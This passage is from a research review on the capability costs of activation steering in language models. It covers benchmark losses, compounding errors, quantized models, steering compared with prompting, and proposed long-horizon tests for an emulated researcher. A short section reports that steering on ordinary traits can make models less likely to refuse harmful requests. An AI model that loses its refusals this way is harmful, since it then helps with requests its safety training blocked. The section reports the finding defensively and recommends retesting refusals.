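Part of the gap between exams and word problems comes from the number of steered tokens. A multiple-choice answer takes one token, while a word problem takes a chain of reasoning that is steered at every step. Bhandari and Wade found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength when they steered only the newest token. Accuracy fell from 80% to 36% when they steered all the tokens, including those in the question.

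The same difference may explain why other studies disagree about how much steering affects MMLU scores. Izawa and colleagues steered only the tokens of the reply, and scores changed by at most half a point for five of their six traits, even at strengths that made written answers incoherent. Herbster and colleagues also steered the prompt and saw much larger losses. In Raj's experiments, HellaSwag was often the benchmark that set the limit in three of the four models, and it scores whole continuations instead of a single letter.

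A multiple-choice test can also fail to detect incoherence if it compares only the probabilities of the listed answers. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.60 and each of three wrong letters 0.10. Steering then moves most of the probability to nonsense words, leaving 0.03 for the correct letter and 0.005 for each wrong one. The test still counts the answer as right because the correct letter is the most likely of the four, even though the model would produce nonsense if it wrote freely.

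A small increase in the error rate also adds up over many steps. Suppose steering raises the chance of a mistake from 1% to 2% per step. On a one-step question, accuracy falls by 1 point. The chance of getting through ten steps without a mistake falls from 90% to 82%, and for fifty steps it falls from 61% to 36%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. Models catch some of their own mistakes, which would reduce the loss, but steering might make them worse at it.

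Steering can raise a trait score while making an answer much less coherent. In one example from Izawa and colleagues, the prompt told Qwen to be humorous, and the user asked how to recycle household items. Without steering, the answer scored 88 for humour and 78 for coherence. At a coefficient of 1, humour rose to 91 while coherence fell to 46. At 2.5, coherence was close to zero, and much of the text was the word "like" repeated. The prompt had already produced nearly all the humour, so the vector added little and damaged the answer. Adding a vector to a detailed description of a researcher could have the same effect.

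Open-ended answers can also fail to move in the intended direction. Raj had a language model score answers to 24 questions per behaviour from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as planned, falling from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 or rising to 2.77, depending on the direction. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered, although the same vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions. For 12 of the 288 combinations of model and question, at least one answer ran to 4,096 tokens without ending. Raj did not score these, so the results slightly understate the damage.

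### Compressed models and sudden failures

People who run open-weight models often compress them to save memory, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Bhandari and Wade tested whether steering harms performance more in compressed models. For each version of a model, they found the steering coefficient that produced a given change in behaviour, then measured how much performance dropped on 200 problems from GSM8K. This is fairer than using the same coefficient for every version, since compression might change how strongly a model responds to steering.

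Steering the emotional tone of the text lowered the three uncompressed models' scores by 2 to 5 points. The average drop was 1.0 point smaller at 8 bits (90% interval from 2.6 smaller to 0.7 larger) and 1.7 points smaller at 4 bits (from 6.7 smaller to 3.3 larger). The 4-bit interval is wide, so compressing to 4 bits could still make the drop moderately larger. Compression barely changed the steering vectors, with cosine similarities of at least 0.945 between the compressed and uncompressed versions.

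In one case, compression did far more harm than steering. Compressing Mistral to 4 bits lowered its accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering. An operator who compares a steered model only with the same compressed model without steering would miss this loss.

A loss of 2 to 5 points seems hard to reconcile with the 10 points that Raj found on the same kind of problem, especially since the two studies share three models. The difference is most likely due to steering strength. Bhandari and Wade aimed for at most half of the largest effect they could produce, and they rejected any strength that lowered an uncompressed model's score by more than 10 points. Raj steered as strongly as the exam limits allowed. The two results therefore probably describe different parts of the same trade-off between steering strength and capability, though the behaviours also differed.

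The experiments on length show that damage does not always grow smoothly. As the coefficient rose from 0 to 40, Qwen's typical answer grew from 203 to 258 tokens. Beyond 40, more and more answers ran on toward the limit of 2,048 tokens. Steering toward shorter answers reduced their length by only 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the models abruptly began to return nothing. Llama and Mistral showed very few signs of trouble before they failed. For a long session, it is therefore safer to stay well below the strongest usable setting and to track how often answers fail, since an average score can look healthy until just before the model fails.

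### Prompts compared on eleven side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, testing 23 methods on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model bring up a given concept from a set of 500. The study measured how clearly the concept appeared and tracked eleven side effects, including losses in relevance, fluency, knowledge and mathematics, and changes in social bias.

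None of the activation steering methods expressed the concepts more strongly than a good prompt without also causing more side effects on average. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings of the eleven side effects to check that this did not depend on counting them equally. In more than 99.8% of the weightings, no other method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. That share fell to between 89% and 92% when the weightings favoured just a few side effects.

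The following results for the 2B model with English instructions show the change from the unsteered model. Each measure is scored from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept | Relevance to the question | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Learned steering, all layers | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Learned steering, one layer | +0.78 | −0.59 | −0.38 |
| Difference of averages, one layer | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 |

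The difference of averages, the usual method for making persona vectors, had the weakest effect but still caused noticeable damage. On instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, it conveyed the concept about as well as in English, but relevance fell by 0.61 and fluency by 0.58. A vector made from one kind of text can evidently keep its intended effect on another kind while doing more harm, which matters for a researcher who moves between prose, code and algebra.

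Heyman and Vandeputte developed the learned method in the table, and in their own tests it matched prompting when both produced equally coherent text. Yang and colleagues counted other kinds of damage, such as fluent answers that stray from the question, so their results do not contradict that finding. They may also have put the single-layer methods at a disadvantage by steering them at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model. The best layers in Raj's four models were between 35% and 70% of the way through.

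Weak steering sometimes improved the 2B model's MMLU scores as a side effect, and reversing the direction removed the gain or lowered the scores. This suggests that the concept itself interacted with the exam questions, since a general disturbance would have had a similar effect in both directions.

The study tested prompts only on single requests, before they could lose influence, which is an important gap for an emulated researcher. The concepts were also mostly unlike personas, the mathematics problems came from the easiest level of their benchmark, and the judge scored answers of at most 128 tokens.

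### Side effects on refusals

Steering can also weaken a model's safety training. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering on ordinary traits such as openness can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, report that this side effect is largely separable from the intended effect, and that they greatly reduced it while keeping most of the trait. An operator should therefore retest refusals whenever the vector or its strength changes, even if the trait seems unrelated to safety.

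### Measuring the cost for an emulated researcher

Most of this evidence comes from short tasks and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Meek and colleagues ran long coding sessions, which are closer to real work, but the solve rates were too uncertain to reveal small losses. Steering an emulated researcher would require tests of long reasoning, new ideas and errors over a whole project.

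Long reasoning is the easiest of these to test, because many problems have answers that a program can check. An experimenter could give a model problems of 5, 20 and 100 steps, once with only the researcher's description and once with the vector added. If steering lowers accuracy by about the same amount at every length, it probably does a fixed amount of harm. If the drop grows with length, errors are accumulating, and the result on short problems would badly understate the harm over a week's work. The experimenter would have to steer the model's private reasoning as well as its final answers, as in actual use.

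When a model is generating new ideas, an average quality score can hide the most important loss. A steering vector pushes every answer the same way, so it might improve the typical proposal while removing the rare unusual one. To check for this, the experimenter could collect 50 proposals per problem from each version of the model, count the distinct ones, and have experts rate the best few without knowing which version wrote them. Experts should also rate how closely the proposals resemble the real researcher's thinking, since a vector that produces good but generic ideas has failed to emulate that researcher.

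An experimenter could measure errors over a project by asking the model to reproduce published results from raw data, with a few mistakes planted in the code or notes. The experimenter would then count the mistakes the model introduces, the ones it finds, and the ones that remain at the end. This would test whether steering changes the model's ability to check its own work, which exams cannot measure.

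Such tests would have to be large. By a standard calculation, a test needs about 700 tasks for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 15%. With 64 tasks each, the rate would have to rise to about 29% for the same chance of detection. Counting errors at each step instead of failed projects would provide more data, but errors within one project are often related, so a thousand steps from ten projects provide much less information than a thousand separate tasks.

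The tests should also include replies from late in a session, because testing only the first few would show the drawbacks of steering but very little of its benefit.
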